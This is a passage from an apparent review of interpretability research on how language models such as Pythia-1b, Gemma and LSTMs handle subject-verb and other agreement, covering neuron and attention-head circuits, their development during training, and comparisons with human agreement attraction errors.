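Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1b, which has 131,072 neurons, Yao and colleagues accounted for most of the model's preference with 18 neurons and one attention head. They also traced how this circuit formed during training and compared Pythia-1b with ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M.

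### Computing the two scores

Most of the prompts have the form "The guard near the doctors". The subject is one of 16 nouns for people, and each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to search for the circuit and another 192 to test it.

In the intact model, the average gap between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs is 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the right verb. On the partner prompts, where the other verb is correct, the same calculation gives −3.48. Setting the circuit to its average values lowers the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, and giving it the values from the partner prompts lowers it to −2.29. The two scores are therefore:

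necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

After patching, the model favours the wrong verb by about 10 to 1. After averaging, it still favours the right one by about 2 to 1, so other components must also contribute.

Yao and colleagues looked for the circuit along one route. The route consists of MLP layers 1 to 12 at the subject, head 7 of layer 13, and MLP layers 14 and 15 at the last word before the verb, with layers numbered from 0 to 15. The table compares the circuit with the whole route, which has 114,688 neurons, and with the head alone.

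| Part of the model changed | Gap after averaging | Necessity | Gap after patching | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole route | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |
| Circuit (18 neurons and the head) | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| Head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |

The head accounts for most of the circuit's effect, and the 18 neurons add 11 points to its necessity and 15 to its sufficiency. The other neurons on the route have little effect. When Yao and colleagues left the circuit alone and gave all those other neurons values from random prompts, the gap was 3.68 if the subjects of the random prompts had the same grammatical number as the original subject and 3.54 if they had the opposite number.

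Yao and colleagues chose the neurons partly by hand. They ranked neurons by relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had tested on Pythia-70M, and added a few that write along the direction in which the model stores number. They had 21 candidates and removed the three that mattered least. All 18 remaining neurons are also among the top 35 under integrated gradients, so the selection was not arbitrary, but it may not be the smallest or best possible set.

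### Ten neurons that respond to plural nouns

Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. To see what activates them, Yao and colleagues put 447 nouns after "The", each in the singular and the plural, along with 144 words that are not nouns. One neuron in layer 9 had an average value of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on the other words. The other nine also respond to plural nouns and have similar values on singular nouns and on words such as verbs and adverbs.

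Solinsky and Pakhomov had argued from sparse features that language models mark only the plural. The autoencoder used to extract those features could have produced that asymmetry, but the circuit shows it in the model's own neurons. Pythia's activation function never outputs a value below about −0.17, so a neuron that is strongly positive for plurals cannot be strongly negative for singulars. Pythia would need other neurons to mark the singular in its MLP layers, and the circuit has none at the subject. Neurons in Gemma 2B can take large negative values, and *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* reports one that is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones.

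The circuit does not cover how the model recognises a plural noun. Yao and colleagues excluded MLP layer 0 at the subject because averaging it lowered the probability of the right verb by more than half. Averaging layer 5 had almost no effect. They suggest that layer 0 builds the number information and that the ten neurons pass it on and strengthen it. The drop in probability is weak evidence for this, because averaging layer 0 may also remove much of the information about which word the subject is.

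### One direction in the head and eight neurons after it

At the last word before the verb, head 7 of layer 13 brings in the subject's grammatical number. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that carries this information. Swapping the output along that direction gave a sufficiency of 71.5%, while swapping the other 255 dimensions gave −3.3%.

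The direction alone has a slightly larger effect than the whole head, at 68%. Tanyel and Ayvaz treat such an excess as a warning sign, but this one is small, and the opposite effect of the remaining dimensions explains it. A dormant pathway is still possible, but these numbers give little reason to suspect one.

The other eight neurons are at the same word, in layers 14 and 15. Three of them favour the right verb form. One of these is active after plural subjects, where it raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have", and the other two after singular subjects. So the model has separate neurons for singular and plural here, although the ten neurons at the subject mark only the plural.

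The last five neurons favour the wrong form. Four are active after plural subjects and one after singular subjects. Averaging the five increased the gap by 24.7%, from 3.48 to about 4.34. Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted to describe the mechanism rather than find the highest-scoring components. A search that added only components that improve accuracy, like Africa's search for heads in GPT-2, would have left them out.

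### Other constructions

If the circuit holds a general number variable, it should also control the verb in sentences that Yao and colleagues did not use to find it. They tested the circuit on three more constructions and on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for which they wrote the partner sentences by hand.

| Sentences | Example | Intact gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
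|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| Simple | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

The scores vary little, even for the natural sentences. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new verb pairs.

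Yao and colleagues then moved the circuit's values from one construction to another. Values from a sentence with a subject relative shifted the verb preference after "The guard near the doctors" by 97% of the full distance. Values from object relatives shifted it by 95%, and values from other sentences with a prepositional phrase shifted it by 84%. This is the most direct evidence so far that different constructions share a mechanism, because a value computed in one construction largely determines the verb preference in another. Overlap between the sets of neurons is weaker evidence, since the same neurons could do different things in each construction.

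Values from simple sentences worked less well, at 59%, probably because the number of an adjacent subject does not have to travel.

The circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Patching lowered the gap only from 3.70 to 0.56, for a sufficiency of 42%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons work only after a noun phrase, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the circuit also works after "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb. Other neurons may take over after an adverb, or information about the subject's number may travel by another route. Either way, the 18 neurons do not determine the verb in every construction, which a cause that implemented the agreement rule would do.

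The relative clauses also contain only singular nouns, so the test has no prompts like "The guard that liked the doctors", and the subject is the first noun in all five rows of the table. A further test puts another noun first, in prompts such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors". Sufficiency was 85%, and the model's preference still followed "guard", so the circuit does not simply carry the number of the first noun. But the added nouns were always singular and followed a preposition. A model that ignored nouns after prepositions and used the first remaining noun would do equally well.

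A high score does not show that a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same components recur from one example to the next, or specific, meaning that they matter more for one task than for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for both properties on six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions, in five models. Circuits of heads and whole MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, since removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons were specific, but a typical example shared only about 4% of its neurons with the set that recurred in at least half of the examples.

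Those tasks did not include agreement. The plural neurons in Pythia-1b respond to hundreds of nouns, suggesting they are more consistent than that. Yao and colleagues did not check what else the model loses when they average the circuit, so the neurons' specificity is unknown. A neuron that responds to plural nouns could well affect other words that depend on number.

### Agreement arrives early and the circuit keeps changing

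Yao and colleagues repeated the measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. After 512 of the 143,000 training steps, every model still preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject. By step 2,000, Pythia-1b chose both verbs correctly in 99.0% of pairs. The median across the ten runs of Pythia-410M was 96.9% (range 88.5% to 100%).

After that, behaviour changed little. Pythia-1b finished at 94.8%, and the median for Pythia-410M was 91.7%. But the components producing that behaviour changed a great deal, as the next table shows for Pythia-1b. The second column gives the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject that together are at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. The other columns give the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency scores.

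| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 31% | 49% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 24% | 51% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 18% | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 15% | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 14% | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 14% | 4% | 67% |

The number of neurons needed to reach 50% fell from 555 to 21 and then rose slightly. Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so small differences may not be real. The large drop could have occurred because relevance patching ranked neurons less accurately early in training, which would inflate the early counts. This explanation is less likely because a variant of the method that also counts effects passing through later MLP layers gave nearly the same result at steps 2,000 and 143,000, although the two variants could share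 an error.

As the circuit shrank during training, it mostly kept the same neurons. All 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set.

In contrast, the heads that carried the number changed during training, from two heads in the last layer to head 7 of layer 13. Yao and colleagues also measured how much of each neuron's effect disappeared when they blocked one of the heads. Neurons that had worked through head 7 of layer 15 gradually came to work through the layer 13 head.

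The move to an earlier layer may have made the final stage of the circuit possible. A head in the last layer contributes almost directly to the model's output, while a head in layer 13 is followed by two layers of neurons that can process its output. The relevance scores fit this explanation, since the highest score of any neuron at the last word before the verb rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training.

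### Ten runs of a smaller model

The neuron count fell in all ten runs of Pythia-410M. The eight runs that had no unusual problems in training needed between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000, and between 6 and 58 at the end.

The leading heads changed during training, with no consistent pattern across the ten runs. No run had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end, and the most important head changed in six runs. The new head was in an earlier layer in three of those six, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. The final leading head scored between 32% and 88%, so not every run ends up relying on one head as much as Pythia-1b does.

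In the other two runs, prediction error jumped suddenly late in training, and the neuron count rose sharply again at those points. One model partly lost agreement and had to relearn it, and still needed 255 neurons at the end. The other kept choosing the right verb throughout, even though the neurons that produced agreement were replaced. None of the 12 it had needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 it needed at the end.

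Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking circuit with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later finds a general solution. The comparison is loose, because Pythia-1b already chose the right verb on almost all the test prompts at step 2,000. There is also no evidence that the later circuit is closer to a grammatical rule. A smaller circuit is easier to describe but can depend on cues just as much, and Yao and colleagues did not test whether the early circuit transfers between constructions. The number of pairs with an error rose from 2 of 192 at step 2,000 to 10 at the end of training, and the final errors all involve an attractor.

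### A stable algorithm or only stable behaviour

An earlier study of the same models reported more stability. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They concluded that individual components change during training but the algorithm they implement stays the same.

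Tigges and colleagues showed this for only one task, which was choosing the right name rather than agreement. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, one head that copied the right name stopped doing so partway through training, and other heads made up for it. At every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, the three steps they had identified in the final model still generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each stage. For agreement, they measured how much more probability the models gave to verbs that agree than to verbs that do not, the size of the circuit, and how much its components overlapped between checkpoints, but they did not measure the steps.

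Whether the agreement algorithm stays the same during training depends on how much detail its description includes. Throughout training, neurons at the subject encode its number and an attention head carries the number to the last word, even though the head that does this changes in Pythia-1b. But the neurons that process the number after it arrives gain most of their importance later in training, so the algorithm would count as having changed if the description included them.

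In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) also studied Pythia-1b. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once to compare features between them. Accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about step 2,000, and then stayed level. Some important early features detected particular word pieces, such as the "-ans" in "vans". Later ones detected broader classes, including plural nouns for people and, near the end, prepositions.

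One would expect a shift from word pieces to word classes if a model gradually replaced cues with something more general. But the researchers assigned the labels themselves, the labels cover only the top features in one middle layer, and a detector for plural nouns does not identify which noun is the subject. The late preposition feature does fit the final circuit in one respect. Head 7 of layer 13 gets almost none of its number information from the preposition's position early in training, but a substantial part by the end.

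In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) studied a model trained on computer code. For each of 169 elements of Python, he tracked the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it. For the 16 elements whose grammar dictates a later symbol, such as the colon after "for x in y", prediction error levelled off within the first 4% of training, but the set of most responsive neurons kept changing until the end. Removing an early set from the final model did not do clearly more damage than removing random neurons.

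Pythia-1b retained far more of its neurons, which may be partly because the studies used different methods. Wilam selected 7,373 neurons per element by how strongly they respond, whereas Yao and colleagues selected a few dozen by their estimated effect on the verb. A small set of neurons with a large effect could persist even as the much larger set that merely responds to a construction keeps changing.

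### How the head finds the subject

The circuit explains how the number of "guard" reaches the verb, but not why the verb agrees with "guard" rather than "doctors". That depends on the attention weights of head 7, and Yao and colleagues did not examine what determines those weights. Patching could not have revealed this, because the prompts in each pair differ only in the subject's number, as in the GPT-2 study by Finlayson and colleagues.

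They measured where the head gets its information by swapping its input from one position at a time. The effect was 0.38 for the subject, 0.18 for the preposition and 0.02 for the noun after it, "doctors". The swap leaves that noun unchanged, so the low figure is not evidence that the head ignores it.

The ten pairs that the final model gets wrong show that the attractor's number reaches the output. It could come through head 7 or through head 2 of layer 15, which Yao and colleagues left out of the circuit although it scores 14% by itself. It could also enter after both heads, since the attractor is the last word before the verb and the neurons at that position can respond to it directly.

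To help separate these possibilities, researchers could keep the subject, change "doctors" to "doctor", and record the value along the one direction in head 7. If the value changes, the channel carries a mixture of the two nouns' numbers. If it doesn't, the head selects the right noun and the interference comes from elsewhere. Comparing "The toys of the boy" with "The toys that the boy" would show whether the head's attention follows grammar.

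## Whether other agreement rules and other languages use the same components

The circuit in Pythia-1b handles English subjects and verbs, but English has other agreement rules. A determiner has to match its noun, as in "this key" and "these keys". An anaphor, a word such as "themselves" that refers back to a noun, has to match that noun, as in "The boys hurt themselves". Verbs also agree with their subjects in many other languages. A general agreement mechanism should serve several of these rules and languages, so researchers have looked for shared components.

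Finding that the same components matter in two tasks is only weak evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. A verb agrees with its subject, while "these" agrees with the noun that follows it. A neuron that responds to plural nouns could help with both rules even if the model picks out the noun differently for each. Moving a value from one task to the other, as Yao and colleagues did between English constructions, gives better evidence that the model reuses a computation.

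Overlap in location also has to exceed chance. Two sets of sizes *a* and *b*, drawn at random from *N* components, share *a* × *b* / *N* components on average.

### Units that respond to agreement errors

Kryvosheieva and colleagues borrowed their method from brain research, where scientists locate the regions that process faces by comparing the brain's responses to faces with its responses to other objects. They used BLiMP, a collection of 67 English grammar tests. Each test has 1,000 sentence pairs, and each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The seven models they studied had 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

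A unit in this study is one number in the running total that passes from layer to layer. The researchers recorded each unit's size, ignoring its sign, at the end of every sentence. For each unit, they computed a t-statistic, which is the difference between the averages for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences divided by the uncertainty of that difference. The 1% of units with the highest t-statistics formed the set for that test. GPT-2 XL has 76,800 units, so each set contains 768. Two random sets of that size would share about 8 units, or 1%.

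| Sets compared | Units in common |
|---|---|
| Same test, two halves of its sentence pairs | 63–95% |
| Two determiner-noun tests | 69% |
| Two subject-verb tests | 40% |
| Two anaphor tests | 23% |
| Tests of different kinds of agreement | 15–23% |
| An agreement test and sentences with a swapped word | 13% |
| An agreement test and a test of another grammar rule | 6–8% |
| Two sets from grammatical sentences with random labels | 1% |

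The different kinds of agreement share far more units than expected by chance, and about two to four times as many as they share with other grammar rules. No unit was in the set for every one of the 67 tests, which is evidence against a general store of grammar.

Units that store number are unlikely to explain this overlap. If singular and plural nouns are equally common in the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a unit that only records number has the same average activation in both, so the method would not select it. The selected units respond to the mismatch. One of the two anaphor tests concerns gender ("herself" or "himself"), so storing number cannot explain the 23% overlap between them.

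However, the units might respond to any word that does not fit. To check this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, without breaking any grammar rule. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals made up 13% of the agreement sets. They conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But 13% is close to the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement, and higher than the figures for other grammar rules, so responses to unexpected words could account for much of the overlap.

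### What the ablations leave open

Removing the selected units lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but the effect varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 percentage points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.7 in Mistral-7B, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. In the other four models it fell by 3.9 to 5.5 points.

When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the units to an average value instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points, compared with 5.8 for random units. This check is weaker than it sounds because they used a single average over all units in all layers. In most of the models that average was almost zero, so setting units to it was nearly the same as setting them to zero.

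In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) criticise an earlier study that selected units in this way. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and zeroing them can damage a model whatever their function. This objection applies only partly to the agreement study. Doubling all of a unit's values leaves its t-statistic unchanged, so size alone does not make a unit more likely to be selected, and the sets selected from randomly labelled sentences overlapped only at chance level. But the researchers did not match the random units for size, so zeroing the selected units could do more damage simply because they are larger.

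Kryvosheieva and colleagues also measured the effect of ablating each set of units only on that set's own grammar test, so their results do not show whether removing the subject-verb units would harm determiner-noun agreement. They acknowledge that the importance of the shared units still needs testing. Their study shows that the units overlap in location, but not that the models reuse a computation.

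### Running one task's circuit on another

Hanna and colleagues tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another, using ten tasks and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language. These included subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns ("Maria said that she"), and the wug test, in which a model has to continue "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" with "trults". The other five, such as naming a country's capital, required knowledge or reasoning.

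Each circuit was a set of connections between attention heads, MLP blocks, the input and the output. The researchers ranked the connections by their estimated effects and kept the fewest top-ranked ones needed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance. For subject-verb agreement, the circuit contained 0.71% of all connections on average.

Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Two random circuits that each contained 1% of the connections would score about 0.005. The median was 0.15 for pairs of tasks about form and 0.11 for pairs with one task about form and one about knowledge or reasoning. Both medians are far above chance, but they are so similar that we can learn little about grammar in particular from the overlap.

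For the second comparison, Hanna and colleagues ran the model on one task with another task's circuit intact and every other connection set to its value from an altered input. On a scale where 1 is full performance, median faithfulness was 0.11 between tasks about form, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. When they built circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks instead of connections, the subject-verb circuit also did relatively well on pronoun gender and the wug test.

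Running one task's circuit on a second task gives better evidence of reuse than overlap alone, because the components have to perform that task. But they compute new values from the new input, and the circuits of whole components contain about a quarter of the model, which is enough to include separate parts for different tasks. The subject-verb circuit also worked relatively well for choosing between "never" and "ever", where no word has to match another in number, so whatever these circuits share may not be specific to agreement.

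### Neurons shared between languages

Mueller and colleagues looked for neurons that affect the verb in more than one language. They translated the English templates into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They then compared English with French, German and Dutch in two multilingual models, the left-to-right XGLM and multilingual BERT. For each language and construction, they took the 30 neurons with the highest indirect effects.

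Sets this small would share almost no neurons by chance. Multilingual BERT has 9,984 neurons, so two random sets of 30 would share 0.09 neurons on average and have an 8.6% chance of sharing at least one. In XGLM, which has 25,600 neurons, the average would be 0.04.

In XGLM, English and French shared significantly more neurons than expected by chance for every pair of constructions, and the results for German and Dutch looked similar. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was significant only between agreement across a prepositional phrase and agreement in other cases where words separate the subject and verb. Even in XGLM, most neurons were used for only one language, and constructions within a language overlapped more than different languages did.

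Mueller and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right may explain the difference. However, they tested only one multilingual model of each kind, and XGLM has about five times as many parameters as multilingual BERT, so size could also matter.

In XGLM, two languages shared no more neurons for the same construction than for different ones. This fits a general signal for number better than separate sets of neurons for each construction. Some of the overlap may also depend on the particular words tested. When the researchers retested English with shorter, more common nouns and verbs, the top neurons for the same construction partly changed. English overlapped most with French, with which it shares much vocabulary.

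The neurons in this study affect the verb in each language. But the researchers exchanged values only between sentences of the same language, so this result, too, shows only that the model uses some of the same neurons for each language.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar mixture in Gemma-3-4B. Agreement tests in English and Russian shared 10.0% of their units, and those in English and Chinese shared 2.2%, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The low figure for Chinese is unsurprising because its tests cover pronouns and classifiers (words that link a numeral to a noun), not subject-verb agreement.

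They then compared subject-verb agreement in 90 languages. The overlap ranged from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar grammar shared more units. Similar grammar may not be the cause, though, because closely related languages also share words and endings.

### An English direction that changes Spanish verbs

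*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* gives the clearest evidence that a model reuses components between languages. The researchers tested Gemma 2B in English and Spanish, using prompts with a relative clause after the subject. They patched each attention head at the last word before the verb, and head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect in both languages. The model has 144 heads, so two heads picked at random would match less than 1% of the time.

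They then looked for the direction along which this head's output varied most across the English prompts. Singular and plural subjects fell on opposite sides of it. To test whether the same direction carries number in Spanish, they changed the head's output on Spanish prompts, with α again setting the strength:

new output = old output ± α × English direction

Adding the direction made the model favour plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it had the reverse effect. In one example, the ten most likely next words at first included the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue". After the change, the list had the plural forms "son" and "eran" instead. Common words such as "de" and "en" stayed on the list.

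Later parts of the model therefore respond correctly to an English number signal in a Spanish sentence. Measuring the overlap between sets of neurons could not have shown this. However, the final steps are not identical in the two languages. One neuron in layer 17 is active only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in Spanish, Italian and other languages, but not in English.

The researchers chose α on separate examples to get a suitable effect, so the change may have been larger than any that occurs naturally. Copying the head's value along this direction from an English sentence into a Spanish one would avoid that problem. The effect was weaker in Gemma 2 2B, a later model, where the English direction fully reversed the verb's number only after plural Spanish subjects. The experiment covers two related languages and one model family.

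It also doesn't show how the model picks out the subject. Head 7 spreads its attention broadly over the prompt, and the words after the subject already receive information about its number in the middle layers. Other components may therefore select the number that the head passes on, perhaps by different means in each language.

### German articles and memorisation

A study of German gives a possible reason to doubt that models use general agreement rules at all. The German word for "the" depends on the noun's gender and on its case, which marks its role in the sentence. Several of the twelve combinations have the same form:

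| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) ask whether models work out gender and case before choosing an article, or remember which article goes with which context. They studied six models, mostly German versions of BERT and GPT-2 or similar models.

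The researchers hid a German article in each sentence and calculated how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make a different article more likely. For example, they used sentences with masculine and feminine nouns in the nominative to learn an update that replaces "der" with "die". A small second network compressed these calculations into one number and converted that number into an update for the model's parameters. The researchers then applied the update and measured the probability of each article in all twelve combinations of gender and case.

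If the model followed a rule, the update should affect only the trained combination or others related to it by gender or case. If it had memorised contexts, "die" might also become more likely in unrelated sentences that contain "der".

The results were mixed. One update to GermanBERT was learned from the difference between genitive "der" and accusative "die" with feminine nouns. It raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points for feminine nouns in the genitive, and by 0.66 points for masculine nouns in the nominative, even though these differ in both gender and case from the nouns used to learn the update. Most effects were below one point because the researchers used only updates that preserved at least 99% of the model's general performance. LLaMA, the largest model, did not show the clearest of these unexpected effects.

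The updates also changed many of the same parameters. Drechsel and colleagues compared the 1,000 most affected parameters for each update. For updates that swapped the same two articles, the highest overlap in each group averaged 75% to 90% across the models. For a control group of updates with no articles in common, the highest overlap averaged 38.9%. Two random sets of 1,000 would share almost no parameters, since even the smallest model has over 100 million.

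Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. But a model that followed the rule could produce the same results. It might compute gender and case correctly, then use a shared final step to convert them into a word. An update that favoured "die" over "der" at that step would affect every sentence with "der", whatever its grammar, and updates for the same two words would change the same parameters.

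The training procedure does not rule this out. It included sentences from the other ten combinations as examples that needed no change, but these only taught the second network to recognise such sentences. Training did not penalise an update if applying it changed the articles in those sentences.

Invented nouns would separate the two explanations better, because a model cannot have memorised their articles. If a new noun appears with "der" as the subject of a sentence, a model that has learned the rule should use "den" when the noun becomes the direct object. The wug test is the nearest English equivalent among these studies. The five models that Hanna and colleagues tested gave the right form of an invented noun 86% to 93% of the time, so they had not simply memorised each noun's plural. That test is easier than subject-verb agreement in one way, because "one" or "two" gives the number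 directly and the model does not have to find a subject.

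## Agreement attraction errors in models and in people

People also make agreement errors. In 1991, Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller had participants listen to sentence beginnings such as "The key to the cabinets", repeat them and complete them as they liked. Some participants continued with "are", which agrees with "cabinets" instead of the subject, "key". Psychologists call this error agreement attraction. Language models make it too, but not always in the same sentences as people, and the differences help show which cues a model uses.

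### Errors in speaking and reading

*Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) cites average error rates from earlier experiments on speaking. People used a plural verb after 13% of beginnings like "The key to the cabinets", but a singular verb after only 3% of beginnings like "The keys to the cabinet". If they simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, they would make both errors equally often.

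Other experiments count against a nearest-noun rule. In phrases like "The inscription on the door of the toilets", the middle noun causes more errors than the last, although the last is next to the verb. People make about as many errors in questions such as "Are the helicopter for the flights safe?", where the verb comes before both nouns, as in statements.

Wagers and colleagues studied attraction in reading by having participants press a key to reveal each word and measuring the time between presses. A verb that disagreed with its subject slowed readers down even without an attractor. In sentences like "The old key unsurprisingly were rusty", they spent 477 milliseconds on the word after the verb, compared with 374 in the grammatical versions. A plural attractor, such as "cabinets", between a singular subject and "were" reduces this slowdown, so readers notice the error less.

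The attractor does not have to be between the subject and the verb. In "The musicians who the reviewer praise so highly", the subject of "praise" is "reviewer", and "musicians" is outside the clause. The plural "musicians" still made the wrong verb easier to read.

### Two explanations of human attraction

One explanation is that people store the wrong number for the subject phrase. The plural mark on "cabinets" spreads step by step through the phrase until the whole of "the key to the cabinets" counts as plural. If only plural nouns have a mark, singular attractors would cause few errors because they have nothing to spread. Deeply embedded nouns would have less effect because their mark has further to travel.

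The other explanation is that people store the number correctly but retrieve the wrong noun. When a reader reaches "were", they search memory for a plural subject. "Key" is a subject but not plural, and "cabinets" is plural but not a subject, so the reader sometimes retrieves "cabinets" and misses the error. When the reader reaches "was", they search for a singular subject. "Key" matches both features and "cabinets" matches neither, so the reader is unlikely to retrieve the wrong noun.

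The explanations make different predictions for grammatical sentences. If readers store "the key to the cabinets" as plural 10% of the time, they should accept "were" 10% of the time and stumble over "was" equally often. If the problem is retrieval, they should make errors only with "were".

Wagers and colleagues found attraction only in ungrammatical sentences and concluded that it arises during retrieval. Some earlier experiments had found slower reading in grammatical sentences with a plural attractor, but Wagers and colleagues suspect that this is because plural nouns are slower to process in general. Even without an attractor, their participants spent 480 milliseconds on the word after a plural subject and 417 on the word after a singular one.

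### Relative clauses in recurrent networks

Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, gave people and networks the same sentence beginnings. They recruited 384 people, who chose between "is" and "are" after phrases like these:

- The demo tape from the popular rock singers
- The demo tape that promoted the rock singers

Linzen and Leonard trained 40 LSTMs on 1.27 million sentence beginnings from Wikipedia to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. Twenty of the networks had 50 units and the other 20 had 1,000.

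People and networks both made more errors when the second noun (the attractor) differed in number from the subject, and most of all when the subject was singular. But people made slightly fewer errors when the attractor was in a relative clause than in a prepositional phrase, while the networks made many more. With a singular subject and a plural attractor in a relative clause, people were wrong 22.6% of the time. In their worst condition, networks with 1,000 units were wrong 24% of the time and those with 50 units 30%. Much of the contrast comes from prepositional phrases, where the networks did better than people.

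A second experiment used beginnings like "The bird that ate the worms near the trees", with "worms" and "trees" each either singular or plural. In people, only the number of the noun closer to the subject affected the error rate. Making both nouns plural led to errors 12.7% of the time, no more often than making only "worms" plural. In the networks, two plural nouns caused more errors than one, as we would expect if a network adds up signals from several nouns.

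The networks made few errors with a single plural noun in the prepositional phrase, whether it came before or after the relative clause. The noun in the relative clause caused most of the errors. When Linzen and Leonard moved the relative clause after the prepositional phrase, as in "The bird near the trees that eats the worms", the error rate more than doubled.

The researchers suspected that the networks had learned that relative clauses are usually short, so they tested longer ones, changing "The lion that the tigers ate" to "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate". A verb in the position of "ate" should agree with "tigers", and the verb after "ate" should agree with "lion". As the clause grew longer, the networks made fewer errors on the verb after "ate" but more on the verb inside the clause, where they increasingly chose the number of "lion" although "tigers" was the last word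 they had read. A network that recognised the end of the clause from its structure would not improve on one verb while getting worse on the other. Clause length is therefore one of the cues that these networks use to find the subject.

### Six human experiments on one network design

Training can change these errors. Arehalli and Linzen (2020), in *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, trained five LSTMs of the kind Gulordava and colleagues had used, this time to predict every next word, and repeated six human experiments on them. For the experiments on speaking, they calculated the networks' probability of error in the same way as the relative-clause study of BERT and compared it with people's error rates.

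| Example | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| The demo tape from the popular rock singers / that promoted the rock singers | More attraction from the prepositional phrase | Same |
| The threat to the presidents of the companies | More attraction from the noun closer to the subject | More attraction from the noun closer to the verb |
| The boy or the girls / the boys or the girl | More plural verbs when the plural noun comes last | Same |
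| The gang on the motorcycles / near the motorcycles | More plural verbs after "on", which suggests separate riders | No difference |
| The waitress who sat the girls / sat near the girls | More attraction after "near" | No difference |
| The musicians who the reviewer praise | Attraction only in ungrammatical sentences | Attraction in both, but stronger in ungrammatical ones |

Arehalli and Linzen count the experiments in the first, third and last rows as successes. The first result is the opposite of Linzen and Leonard's earlier finding. Arehalli and Linzen suggest that predicting every word, including the verbs inside relative clauses, teaches a network more about clauses than predicting one verb per sentence does. If so, the earlier mismatch with people was not due to a fixed limit of recurrent networks.

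The second row shows a remaining mismatch between the networks and people. In the networks, the noun closer to the verb had about three times as large an effect as the noun closer to the subject. Arehalli and Linzen can explain all the results on an attractor's position with two factors, its distance from the verb and whether a clause boundary separates them. The networks thus seem sensitive to clauses but not to how deeply a noun is embedded within a phrase.

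### Why the match in grammatical sentences is weak evidence

For the two experiments on reading, Arehalli and Linzen used surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. People's reading times rise roughly in proportion to it.

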